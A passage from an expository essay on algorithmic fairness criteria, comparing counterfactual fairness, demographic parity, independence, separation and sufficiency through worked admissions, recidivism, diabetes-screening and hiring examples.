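This is a good answer to the charge that the question is meaningless, but it requires the analyst to list the specific changes, and different lists can produce different counterfactual scores. A single arrow labelled "race" doesn't show which list was chosen. A claim about how schools would have treated a pupil is easier to understand and dispute than one about what she would have been like as a member of another race.

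### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to a much simpler test, which compares average predictions between groups. If they are right, nobody needs to imagine changing anyone's race to check whether a predictor is counterfactually fair.

One half of their argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. This is true in the red-car example, where the fair prediction is 3U and aggressiveness has the same distribution in both groups. Bhadane and colleagues prove the implication for a simple model of the Berkeley admissions that has no unrecorded common causes. The implication fails for Baer and colleagues' insurer, where religion doesn't affect premiums but premiums still differ between religions. It therefore requires that nothing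 influences both group membership and the traits behind the prediction.

The other half is that any predictor with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter do this by treating the predictor's output as the person's unobserved trait. The output has the same distribution in every group, so it can serve as a trait that group membership doesn't influence. Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construction with a real cause of people's features.

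Suppose test scores average 50 in one group and 60 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A college ranks applicants by how far they score above their own group's average, which satisfies demographic parity. An applicant from the first group who scores 60 is one standard deviation above her group's average. The score she would have had in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would get in the two groups.

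| Correlation ρ | Her expected score in the other group | Standard deviations above that group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 |

The college's ranking is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, which means that everybody would keep their position relative to their group if they had belonged to the other group. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Silva concludes that parity leads to counterfactual fairness only with strong causal assumptions, which contribute more to the result than parity does.

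The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose their own causal model, and they cite Nilforoshan and colleagues' finding that parity isn't enough once the model is fixed. Their practical complaint also has some merit, because on three data sets, including the law students, two simple methods that rescale predictions within each group outperformed the original paper's algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. An analyst who assumes ρ = 1 could have used such a method from the start. A causal model is worth building when there is evidence for it, or when only some paths are objectionable.

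### Two theorems about cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that has a limited number of places and must satisfy one of these criteria. They assume that each stakeholder assigns a value to admitting each applicant. In their example, this value is the applicant's chance of graduating plus a bonus for members of the target group, and stakeholders can disagree about the size of the bonus.

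Their first theorem has three main conditions:

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting, and on how to rank applicants within the same group.
- Applicants' values are spread out smoothly, and an applicant's real value doesn't determine the value they would have had as a member of another group.
- The criterion compares applicants within a finite number of categories, at least two of which contain members of every group.

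Under these conditions, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that every stakeholder would prefer some other policy within the same limit on places. The result also covers counterfactual fairness. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

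If stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group, the best policies set a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so the college has only one number to choose. The fairness criterion imposes several conditions, and one of these policies can satisfy them all only by coincidence.

The second theorem covers path-specific fairness that compares applicants with identical recorded features. It assumes that there are finitely many combinations of features and that each one occurs. It also assumes that any applicant would have had some chance of having any other combination if they had belonged to another group, except that features race doesn't affect along the barred paths would stay the same. An applicant's chance of admission can then depend only on those unaffected features.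 The college records only race and a test score that race affects, so it must give every applicant the same chance. If it also recorded age, admission could depend on age alone.

The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. In the counterfactual world they could have any score, and the criterion requires their average chance there to equal their actual chance. Since their actual chance is the highest, the average can equal it only if every score carries the same chance.

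### The admissions simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the target group, to a college that could admit half. They valued each admission at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus 0.25 for members of the target group. Under both counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission.

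| Policy | Admitted from target group | Admitted from other group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 33,300 | about 31,000 |
| Top half of each group by test score | 16,700 | 33,300 | about 38,000 |

These approximate figures follow from the simulation's published equations. If the college used the second policy but replaced a few admitted applicants from the other group with members of the target group, it would have more diversity than with the lottery and still far more graduates. The lottery also hurts well-prepared applicants from the target group, who would be almost certain of a place under the second policy.

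But whether the lottery is necessary depends on an assumption about counterfactual scores that the college can't check, and about 7,000 graduates depend on that assumption. In the simulation, changing an applicant's race alters their score by an amount that varies from person to person. The same records of race and scores would also fit if everybody kept their percentile when their race changed, the equivalent of ρ = 1. Admitting the top half of each group would then satisfy counterfactual fairness, and neither theorem would apply, because an applicant's real score would determine the counterfactual one. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed relationships to be rare, and they are probably right about people.

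The lottery also results from how little the college knows. If it could measure academic preparation directly, it could admit everyone above a single cut-off. In the simulation only preparation and admission influence graduation, so no other policy would produce more graduates. This policy would satisfy path-specific fairness because race affects preparation along the path that the committee accepts. The theorems would not apply to it, because changing race along the barred path would no longer affect how much the college valued an applicant. A college facing a lottery might therefore do better to gather more information than to abandon the criterion.

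### Universal constraints and individual rights

The theorems are strong evidence against requiring every decision to satisfy counterfactual or path-specific fairness exactly, but much weaker evidence against the criteria themselves. The first theorem shows that a better policy exists but not how much better it is, and it doesn't cover policies that satisfy a criterion only approximately. In the red-car example, the counterfactually fair prediction is also the most accurate one. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't limited to causal criteria.

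They suggest choosing policies by their expected consequences and counting preferences such as diversity in the value of each admission. This avoids the lottery, but it still requires estimates of what each decision would cause. Someone also has to decide how many graduates the college should give up for a more diverse class. An auditor could keep using counterfactuals to estimate how much of a gap comes from test preparation, without requiring that part to be zero.

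A defender of individual rights could object to the test because "every stakeholder" covers only people who judge the policy by graduation and diversity. It leaves out applicants who just want a place, and many of those with low scores would prefer the lottery. The defender would also deny that agreement among stakeholders makes a policy fair. If a shop's owner, staff and customers all preferred to hire people of one race, an applicant turned away because of her race would still have a complaint.

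This objection supports the idea behind the criteria more than it supports the lottery. A right not to lose a place through unequal access to test preparation doesn't obviously require the college to ignore academic preparation, a factor the committee considered acceptable. A well-prepared applicant could claim that the lottery violates her right to have her work taken into account. Someone who believes in rights can therefore dismiss the first theorem, which relies on preferences, and still be troubled by the second, which shows that the formula forbids something the right allows.

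Silva points out that counterfactual fairness can harm the applicants themselves. A counterfactually fair bank may lend to a business owner whose customers are prejudiced, but the prejudice continues after she gets the loan, and she may end up in debt. Silva replies that much of this harm depends on who pays when a business fails. Governments or charities could cover part of the loss, and a demanding university could let struggling students transfer quickly to a programme that suits them better. These arrangements would make it less risky for an applicant to accept a loan or a place that she might not have got under a purely predictive rule.

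## How flaws in the data point to a criterion

Counterfactual fairness is hard to check directly. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue that a developer who knows how the data arose can sometimes check it with an output-only criterion. They match the criterion to the flaw in the data, using independence if outcomes were recorded unevenly, separation if cases were selected by outcome, and sufficiency if cases were selected by features.

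### A population without flaws

The argument starts from a population in which group membership has no effect on the outcome. Any link between the two in the data comes from how the data were recorded or selected. Anthis and Veitch call such a link "purely spurious". They assume Y ⊥ X | W, A, where W stands for the features that group membership doesn't influence. This means that among people of the same group with the same W, the remaining features give no information about the outcome.

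Unless effects happen to cancel, a counterfactually fair predictor can use only W, because the other features would change if the person's group changed. In the unflawed population, W and the outcome are both unrelated to group, so a predictor based on W satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency. Each flaw in the data causes this predictor to violate two of these three criteria.

**Crime recorded unevenly.** Suppose people in two groups commit crimes equally often, but the police record more of the crimes in one group:

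group → recorded crime ← actual crime ← W → score

Recorded crime is a collider on the path between group and score. It blocks that path as long as we don't condition on it, so independence holds. Separation fails because it compares people with the same record, and conditioning on the record opens the path. Sufficiency also fails, because group affects the record directly and conditioning on a score based on W cannot block that effect.

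**Patients selected by disease.** A hospital has laboratory results only for patients whom a doctor sent for testing. Sick people are more likely to get a test, and so are well-off people:

status → tested ← disease → laboratory result → score

The data include only people who were tested. Testing is a collider, affected by both status and disease, so this selection links the two. Independence therefore fails. Sufficiency also fails, because the score does not lie between status and disease and conditioning on it does not remove their link. Separation still holds because conditioning on disease blocks the path from status to the score, as conditioning on occupation did in the job advertisement example.

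**Customers selected by their finances.** A bank has records only for its own customers, and both group membership and finances affect who becomes one:

group → customer ← finances → repayment, with finances → score

Group and finances are linked among customers. Comparing only people who repaid doesn't remove that link, so independence and separation both fail. But conditioning on a score that reveals a customer's finances blocks the path from group to repayment, so sufficiency holds.

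Invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people illustrate the pattern. In the crime case, 400 people in each group are high-risk, and 60% of them offend, compared with 10% of the rest. The police record 80% of offenders in one group and 40% in the other. In the hospital case, 200 people in each group are sick. Doctors test 160 sick and 320 healthy people in the well-off group, and 120 sick and 80 healthy people in the poorer one. The laboratory result is abnormal for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. In the bank case, the bank has 500 customers from each group. Of these, 400 have strong finances in one group and 200 in the other, and the rest have weak finances. Customers with strong finances repay 90% of the time, and those with weak finances repay 50% of the time.

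| Flaw | Independence: positive predictions | Separation: error rates | Sufficiency: outcomes at the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime recorded unevenly | 40% and 40% | false positives 27% and 35% | 48% and 24% of high-risk people have a record |
| Patients selected by disease | 37% and 58% | equal (10% of each kind) | 82% and 93% of those with abnormal results are sick |
| Customers selected by finances | 80% and 40% | false negatives 12% and 45% | equal (90% and 50% repay) |

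The result for sufficiency holds for the best estimate of repayment, but not for every predictor based on W. Anthis and Veitch's proof conditions on the features in W, whereas sufficiency conditions on the prediction, which may contain less information. Suppose the bank also has customers with medium finances, who repay 70% of the time, and approves everyone with medium or strong finances. If it approves 300 strong and 100 medium customers from one group, and 100 strong and 300 medium from the other, 85% of the first group repay but only 75% of the second. The decision depends on finances alone, so it is counterfactually fair, but it violates sufficiency. By contrast, Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups differ only in how common the outcome is, any predictor that doesn't use group membership satisfies separation, however inaccurate it is.

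### The experiment on income data

Anthis and Veitch tested their idea on the Adult income data. They added a simulated sensitive attribute that split the people into two equal groups. To make the attribute affect a feature, they changed the recorded race of each person in one group to "Other" with 80% probability. They then made three copies of the data, each with a different flaw in that group's records. The probability of introducing the flaw into a record was 80% for measurement error and selection by features, and 50% for selection by outcome.

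They trained three predictors on each copy. The naive predictor used the features and the simulated attribute, and the unaware predictor used only the features. To get the counterfactually fair prediction, they ran the naive predictor twice for each person, once as a member of each group, and averaged the results, weighted by each group's share of the population. This works if the link between group and outcome is purely spurious. Features that group influences then don't improve the predictions of a model that already uses group, so averaging over the groups removes the remaining dependence on group.

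The table gives accuracy on the unflawed data. The last column is for a predictor trained on unflawed data.

| Flaw in the training data | Naive | Unaware | Counterfactually fair | Trained without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.820 | 0.867 |
| Selection by outcome | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Selection by features | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.868 |

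On the flawed data, the naive predictor had looked more accurate in the first two cases, at 0.828 against 0.770 under measurement error and 0.877 against 0.861 under selection by outcome. A developer who tested only on those data would have concluded that fairness reduces accuracy.

Anthis and Veitch also prove that, for either kind of selection, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the flawed data is also the most accurate of all predictors on unflawed data. The result holds for selection by outcome only if the outcome is equally common in both data sets. They have no such result for measurement error, where accuracy depends on how the errors arise. In the experiment, the fair predictor recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to measurement error.

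Most of the gain under selection by outcome came from just deleting the attribute, probably because the simulated attribute changed only one feature, whereas real group membership affects many.

The fairness gaps for the counterfactually fair predictor match the theory well.

| Flaw in the training data | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | less than 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
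| Selection by outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection by features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

The researchers built the assumptions into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching criterion when those assumptions hold. It doesn't test whether a predictor that satisfies the criterion is counterfactually fair, which a developer would need to know.

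### From the criterion back to counterfactual fairness

Anthis and Veitch state their result as an equivalence and suggest that developers can enforce counterfactual fairness with existing tools for enforcing output-only criteria. The equivalence assumes faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. But a tool that trains a predictor to satisfy independence may work by making the influences of group membership cancel, so the assumption is least safe when developers use such tools. Silva describes enforcing independence in this way as akin to creating an unfaithful distribution.

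Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that such independence conditions guarantee nothing about how many people would get the same result in another group. In their simplest case, only group membership and chance affect a yes-or-no result. If half of each group gets a positive result, the share of people whose result would stay the same could be anything from 0% to 100%. It is 0% in the imaginary university department that tossed a coin to decide whether to admit the men or the women.

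Bhadane and colleagues proved the converse for a simple model of the Berkeley admissions. The converse is more useful because a predictor that fails a test of independence can't be counterfactually fair in that model.

Fawkes and Evans also show that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function of the features can be counterfactually fair only if it uses no feature that group membership influences. If race influences every recorded feature, W is empty and the only counterfactually fair predictor gives everyone the same score, like the lottery in the admissions simulation. That predictor trivially satisfies all three criteria, and knowing which flaw the data has doesn't help anyone choose a useful predictor.

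### When group membership affects the outcome

The purely spurious assumption fails whenever group membership changes people's real circumstances and those circumstances affect the outcome. Suppose poverty makes people ill. In the hospital example, status now influences disease and therefore the laboratory result:

status → disease → laboratory result → score

A counterfactually fair predictor can no longer use the laboratory result, because a poorer patient might have been healthy if she had been better off. But a score based on the result still satisfies separation, since conditioning on disease blocks this path too. I think the hospital should choose separation over counterfactual fairness here, because a patient needs treatment for the disease she has, whatever caused it. This argument rests on the purpose of the test and doesn't depend on separation being a stand-in for counterfactual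 fairness.

In the crime example, independence still follows from counterfactual fairness. But if discrimination causes unemployment and unemployment leads to crime, the groups may actually offend at different rates. Equal predictions would then do more than correct the records, as they would when credit ratings reflect real differences in repayment.

A developer may be unable to tell these situations apart. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that measurement bias and historical bias produce very similar patterns in the data but need quite different remedies. In its experiments, enforcing independence reduced violations of every group criterion when the bias came from measurement, which supports the first of the three matches.

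Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that the purely spurious assumption is a limitation. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead considers predictors that may use the sensitive attribute when the causal model is uncertain. It finds that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to independence among people of the same ability. This condition is not output-only, because someone has to define and measure ability.

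### More than one flaw

Real data can have several flaws at once, and then the correspondence may not point to any criterion. Suppose the police record crime unevenly and the data include only people selected by group and by features in W. The selection links group to the score, which breaks independence, and the uneven recording breaks the other two criteria. Tracing the paths for any two of the three flaws shows that no output-only criterion is guaranteed to hold for a counterfactually fair predictor.

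*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrongly recorded outcomes had a major effect on fairness across data sets, models and measures, and interacted significantly with other flaws. Even extreme changes in the number of protected group members in the data had only a minor effect. Developers looking for flaws should therefore probably start with how the outcomes were recorded.

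Choosing the wrong criterion can build a flaw into the predictor. Among the tested patients in the invented hospital, an abnormal result means a 93% chance of disease for a poorer patient and 82% for a well-off one. A score that uses status to report these figures satisfies sufficiency in the hospital's data. But in the whole population, the chance of disease after an abnormal result is 69% in both groups. The score would overstate everyone's risk and give patients with the same result different risks, only because doctors test the groups differently. Pfohl and colleagues prove that when selection depends on both outcome and group, even the best predictor on the selected data may violate sufficiency in the population it is meant for. They conclude that tests on selected data may be invalid without explicit assumptions about the selection.

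### What the data can rule out

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) examine how much can be learned about flaws in data from the data themselves. They assume an unobserved fair world and ask whether a particular flaw could have produced the recorded data from it. One of their invented data sets gives the number of men and women with a positive outcome, such as getting a job.

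| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

If men and women really succeed equally often, recording errors that depend only on a person's sex and true outcome can't explain the table by themselves. No man with a bachelor's degree has a recorded success and no man with a doctorate has a recorded failure, so the men's records must be correct, unless they are so bad that they reverse the truth. The true success rate is therefore 71% for men and, by assumption, for women too. Two thirds of women with doctorates have a recorded success, so the records include at least two thirds of women's real successes. Since 10 women have recorded successes, at most 15 women, or 41%, really succeeded, which is below the required 71%.

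At least two other explanations fit the data. Someone may have selected the people in the data by sex and outcome from a population in which men and women succeed equally often. Favier and colleagues prove that no data can rule out this explanation. Alternatively, men and women with the same degree may succeed equally often, but a third of the women's successes may be missing from the records. That would explain why the women's recorded rates are exactly two thirds of the men's at every degree level. The true success rates would then be 71% for men and 41% for women, because fewer of the women have advanced degrees, and the link between sex and success would not be purely spurious.

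The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Favier and colleagues show that if base rates are equal in the fair world, training a predictor for independence moves it towards that world when the flaw is wrong recording. When the flaw is selection by outcome, the same training can overshoot and move the predictor further away. In the hospital example, the predictor would have to interpret the same laboratory result differently for well-off and poorer patients to equalise the rates of 37% and 58%. These theorems require precise knowledge of each group's outcome probabilities and assume that the flaw doesn't depend on the features, so real data will usually rule out less than the invented table does.

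### Rearrest and reoffending

Anthis and Veitch use recidivism as their main example of measurement error. They suppose that race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits it. In that case, counterfactual fairness matches independence.

The COMPAS records can't confirm this. Rearrest rates of 39% for white defendants and 52% for black defendants would arise if 65% of each group reoffended and the police caught 60% of the white reoffenders and 80% of the black ones. The same rates would arise if 49% of white defendants and 65% of black defendants reoffended and the police caught 80% of the reoffenders in each group. Independence would correct for unequal policing in the first case but remove a real difference in reoffending in the second.

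Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that arrest records misrepresent who offends. They cite estimates that black people account for 29% of American drug arrests but only 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. When they made a model trained on COMPAS data satisfy independence, its accuracy fell by 31% for black defendants and 5% for everyone else. They deny that this is a real loss, because accuracy is measured against rearrest, whereas courts want to know about reoffending.

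This is a good reason not to treat the drop as a loss of public safety, but it isn't evidence that the fairer model predicts reoffending better, or even equally well. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist, so nobody can measure the model's accuracy on reoffending directly. They also repeated the analysis with separation and report equivalent results. But if uneven recording is the problem, separation and independence aren't interchangeable, because only separation relies on the faulty records.

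For violent crime, they cite research that doesn't support a racial difference in offending after controlling for social and economic conditions. That isn't enough to show that the link between race and offending is purely spurious, because if racism affects where people live and what work they can get, controlling for those conditions removes one of the ways race could affect offending.

The evidence of misrecording also varies by offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where the police actively look for offenders. For violent crime, the racial composition of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that in arrest data. The case for independence is therefore weaker for predictions of violent crime than for predictions of any new arrest, although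 the match doesn't prove that offenders of every race are equally likely to be caught. A court could have reason to use different criteria for two scores about the same defendant, one predicting violent crime and the other any new arrest.

Outside data can narrow the disagreement. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found relatively modest racial bias in risk assessment tools when it compared people with similar arrest histories in Harris County. But people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of crimes. So the study used national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate the share of each group's offences that lead to arrest, for each kind of crime, and divided arrests by that share. If one in five offences leads to arrest in one group and one in ten in another, two arrests suggest 10 offences in the first group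 and 20 in the second. The surveys have their own errors, but they don't depend on the police noticing a crime.

What we believe about errors in the records also affects which features a tool should use. In an example from *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), a person who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be rearrested but no more likely to reoffend. Adding the neighbourhood to the model makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. Leaving it out addresses the flaw directly, without requiring equal predictions for every group.

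Choosing a criterion still requires a causal judgement. The COMPAS data cover only people whom the police had already arrested once, so they may be affected by selection as well as misrecording. If they are, no output-only criterion is guaranteed to match counterfactual fairness. Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that people with different causal models can disagree about how far the same criterion is satisfied. A prosecutor who thinks arrests reflect offending and a defence lawyer who thinks they reflect policing could therefore both require counterfactual fairness but disagree about whether a particular score satisfies it.

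## Choosing a criterion for a particular system

People who disagree about what arrest records measure will disagree about which criterion suits those records. A team can't remove such disagreements, but it can write down its assumptions before it sees any results. The work of Baer and colleagues, Kilbertus and colleagues, and Anthis and Veitch suggests a seven-step procedure.

| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
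|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who gains or loses | Someone in charge of the service, and figures on costs and capacity | The team describes the prediction and forgets the decision |
| 2. Find out how the outcome is measured | Access to the people who keep the records | The team uses whatever record is easiest to get |
| 3. Draw a causal graph with people who know the field | Practitioners and people the system affects | Everyone leaves out the same arrow |
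| 4. Sort the features into acceptable and unacceptable | Authority to make moral choices, which engineers usually lack | Developers approve whatever improves accuracy |
| 5. Derive the criterion | Someone who can trace paths through the graph | The team picks a criterion first and draws a graph to fit |
| 6. Test the predictor, and test again under rival graphs | Data on group membership, with enough people in each group | Small groups differ by chance, or the team tries only convenient graphs |
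| 7. Record the reasons and a date for review | Someone with the power to change or withdraw the system | Nobody reads the record |

Applied to a calculator for diabetes risk and a program that screens résumés, these steps lead to nearly opposite criteria.

### The decision and the record of outcomes

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines how doctors decide whom to test for type 2 diabetes. A calculator estimates each patient's risk from facts such as age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), and the doctor offers a test if the risk is above 1.5%. A needless test costs some money and takes some time, while a missed case delays treatment for a disease that can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes.

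In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) score screening by subtracting 1 for each test and adding 70 for each case found. Testing someone with a 2% risk then has an expected gain of 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4, and the break-even risk is 1/70, or about 1.4%. Nobody needs to ration these tests, so offering one to an Asian patient doesn't leave fewer for white patients.

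Suppose a company uses a program to decide which applicants to interview. It can interview only a limited number, so choosing one applicant can mean turning down another. The basis for choosing also differs from the diabetes case. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) lists equality, desert, need and efficiency as principles for allocating goods. Diabetes tests should go to people who need them, whereas most people think interviews should go to applicants who deserve them or would do the job well.

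The two systems differ even more in how they measure outcomes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national survey of about 18,000 adults that includes laboratory results, so their data aren't limited to patients a doctor had already tested. The company measures outcomes by the ratings managers gave past employees. Managers may have judged men and women differently, and they never rated rejected applicants.

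In an invented example of 2,000 employees, men and women do the job equally well. Managers give a high rating to 90% of the men who perform well but only 60% of the women who do, and to 10% of poor performers of either sex. The only useful item on a résumé is experience in a similar job, which 80% of good performers and 20% of poor performers have.

| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
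| Perform well | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Have a high rating | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Have experience | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Perform well, among those with experience | 80% | 80% |
| Have a high rating, among those with experience | 74% | 50% |

The company can see the ratings but not the true performance. To check the ratings, it would need to compare them with something else, such as sales figures or work samples that managers judge without knowing who produced them.

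### The causal graph and the features

Asian adults have more body fat on average than white adults with the same BMI, according to *Clinical performance and health equity implications of the American Diabetes Association's 2023 screening recommendation*. Part of the graph for diabetes might therefore be:

ethnicity → body fat → diabetes ← age

The calculator doesn't record body fat, so ethnicity still helps predict diabetes when the doctor knows a patient's age and BMI. In Coots and colleagues' data, this remained true when they added waist size, family history, income and health insurance.

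The economist Charles Manski thinks doctors don't need a graph. He argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that race is simply another fact that helps predict disease, whatever the reason. He is right that a calculator can be accurate without anyone knowing why groups differ, but a graph also shows which records to distrust. Suppose a hospital trains the calculator on its own diagnoses, and its doctors have found only half the cases among Asian patients. The calculator will then estimate half their true risk, yet it will look well calibrated when checked against those diagnoses.

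For the company, the graph is:

gender → rating ← performance ← experience → score

Gender also influences other things on a résumé, such as names and hobbies. The company can treat experience as a resolving variable and names and hobbies as proxies. An employment gap is harder to classify because it may mean someone's skills are out of date, or only that she spent time raising children. The survey about bail suggests that people care most about relevance, so the company should ask people who know the job, as well as applicants, what a gap shows.

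The disputed feature in the diabetes calculator is ethnicity itself. Its use could stigmatize patients or encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct. Ethnicity is also a crude category. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* reports that risk varied among Asian ethnicities and that, even at a healthy BMI, more than a quarter of Filipino and South Asian men in the study had diabetes. But if the calculator leaves ethnicity out, some patients miss a test they need.

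### Why the criteria differ

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 Asian and 4,000 white patients have the same age and BMI, and 20 of the Asian patients (2%) and 40 of the white patients (1%) have diabetes. A calculator that ignores ethnicity estimates a 1.2% risk for all 5,000 patients, so nobody gets a test. A calculator that uses ethnicity estimates risks of 2% and 1%, so only the Asian patients get a test and doctors find 20 cases, for a net gain of 20 × 70 − 1,000 = 400. Testing all 5,000 patients would find all 60 cases, but at a net loss of 5,000 − 60 × 70 = 800.

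Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate from the survey data that ignoring race and ethnicity would deny a test to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from one. About 9% of white patients would get a test expected to do them more harm than good. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) found a similar pattern among 477,558 patients, where a model without ethnicity underestimated Asian patients' risk and benefited them less.

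The natural criterion for the calculator is therefore calibration within each ethnic group, with the same threshold for everybody. Independence would be a mistake, because to test 85% of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk above about 1% but Asian patients only above about 2.5%. Separation would also require different thresholds. With a single threshold of 1.5%, doctors miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. To bring both figures to 0.7%, they would have to set the threshold at 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, and so refuse tests to Asian patients who would benefit.

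Suppose the company copied the clinic, adding gender to its program and calibrating the scores against managers' ratings. A man with experience would score 0.74 and a woman with the same experience would score 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.6, the company would interview only men, yet its scores would satisfy sufficiency exactly.

The company's graph supports independence instead, as the graph for unevenly recorded crime did, because the rating is again a collider. A program that selects people with experience selects half the men and half the women, and 80% of the selected people in each group perform well. The company can also check independence for every applicant, including those it never hired, whose performance it will never know.

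### Testing under rival graphs

The company's graph could be wrong. Perhaps men have had more chances to gain experience, so that 60% of male applicants have it and only 40% of female applicants do. Selecting on experience then violates independence. But under either graph, men and women with the same experience are selected at the same rate. The company could make this weaker condition its minimum requirement, and separately ask whether the job needs experience or whether the company could train people instead.

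The managers may instead have been right that the women performed less well, in which case the scores of 0.74 and 0.50 would be accurate. I think the company should still reject the scores, because it would otherwise be refusing to interview an experienced woman based on how other women performed. Using group statistics in the clinic gets a patient a test she needs, but using them here denies an applicant the chance to show what she can do.

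Small groups make all such tests unreliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticizes the habit of comparing a single measured gap with a fixed limit and recommends statistical tests that take group size into account. If a company has 50 male and 50 female applicants and gives each a 50% chance of selection, the selection rates for men and women will differ by 10 percentage points or more in over a third of cases.

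Effects that cancel out, like those Yu and colleagues found in some résumé screening, can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each feature contributed to each decision and testing whether a second model can predict people's group from those contributions. This would be a useful check on the résumé program, but it would also flag the diabetes calculator, which uses ethnicity on purpose.

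A result from one disease may not hold for another. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* found that adding race to a model increased the net benefit for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but white and black patients did better with the model that left race out.

Even for diabetes, the case for using ethnicity is weaker than it appears from the 14%. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian patients get the same recommendation with or without it, and that most of the rest are close to the threshold, where a test brings little gain or loss. If a test costs $100, using race and ethnicity is worth about $7.77 per Asian patient and $1.50 per patient overall. They conclude that a loss of trust in medicine could outweigh this benefit. But if doctors could test only the half of the population at highest risk, the benefit for minority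 patients would be about ten times as large. A clinic could therefore reasonably leave ethnicity out today and put it back if tests became scarce, so it has good reason to set a date for review.

Old records are another reason to choose a criterion case by case. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes how St George's, a London medical school, built an admissions program from its staff's past decisions. Staff had rejected applications with poor English, so the program learned to associate foreign birthplaces and certain addresses with rejection. It kept doing so after non-native speakers' English had improved.

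### Published selection guides

Researchers have also published quicker ways to choose a criterion. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics*, offer a flowchart based on twelve considerations:

- whether the user is assessing the data or the predictions
- what type of model it is
- whether the data are biased
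- whether there is a way to measure how similar two people are
- whether there is a requirement for equity between groups
- whether the model gives scores or yes-or-no answers
- whether the threshold is fixed
- whether base rates are equal
- whether it matters more that positive predictions are right (precision) or that the model finds everyone with the outcome (recall)
- whether false positives or false negatives matter more
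- whether fairness matters more for people with or without the outcome
- whether the two outcomes are equally common

Most of these concern the type of prediction or error, and none concerns which features the predictor uses. Barr and colleagues leave the choice of causal criteria to other guides. For résumé screening, their flowchart and the seven steps both lead to independence, but the flowchart does so because employers must meet equity requirements.

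For predicting reoffending, the flowchart leads to a comparison of AUC, which measures how well scores rank people within each group. This comparison could miss the problem with the diabetes calculator, because if adding ethnicity multiplies every Asian patient's predicted odds of diabetes by the same factor, their ranking and the AUC stay the same. The recommendation is also odd for reoffending, since Barr and colleagues suspect bias in the arrest data and AUC is calculated as if those data were correct.

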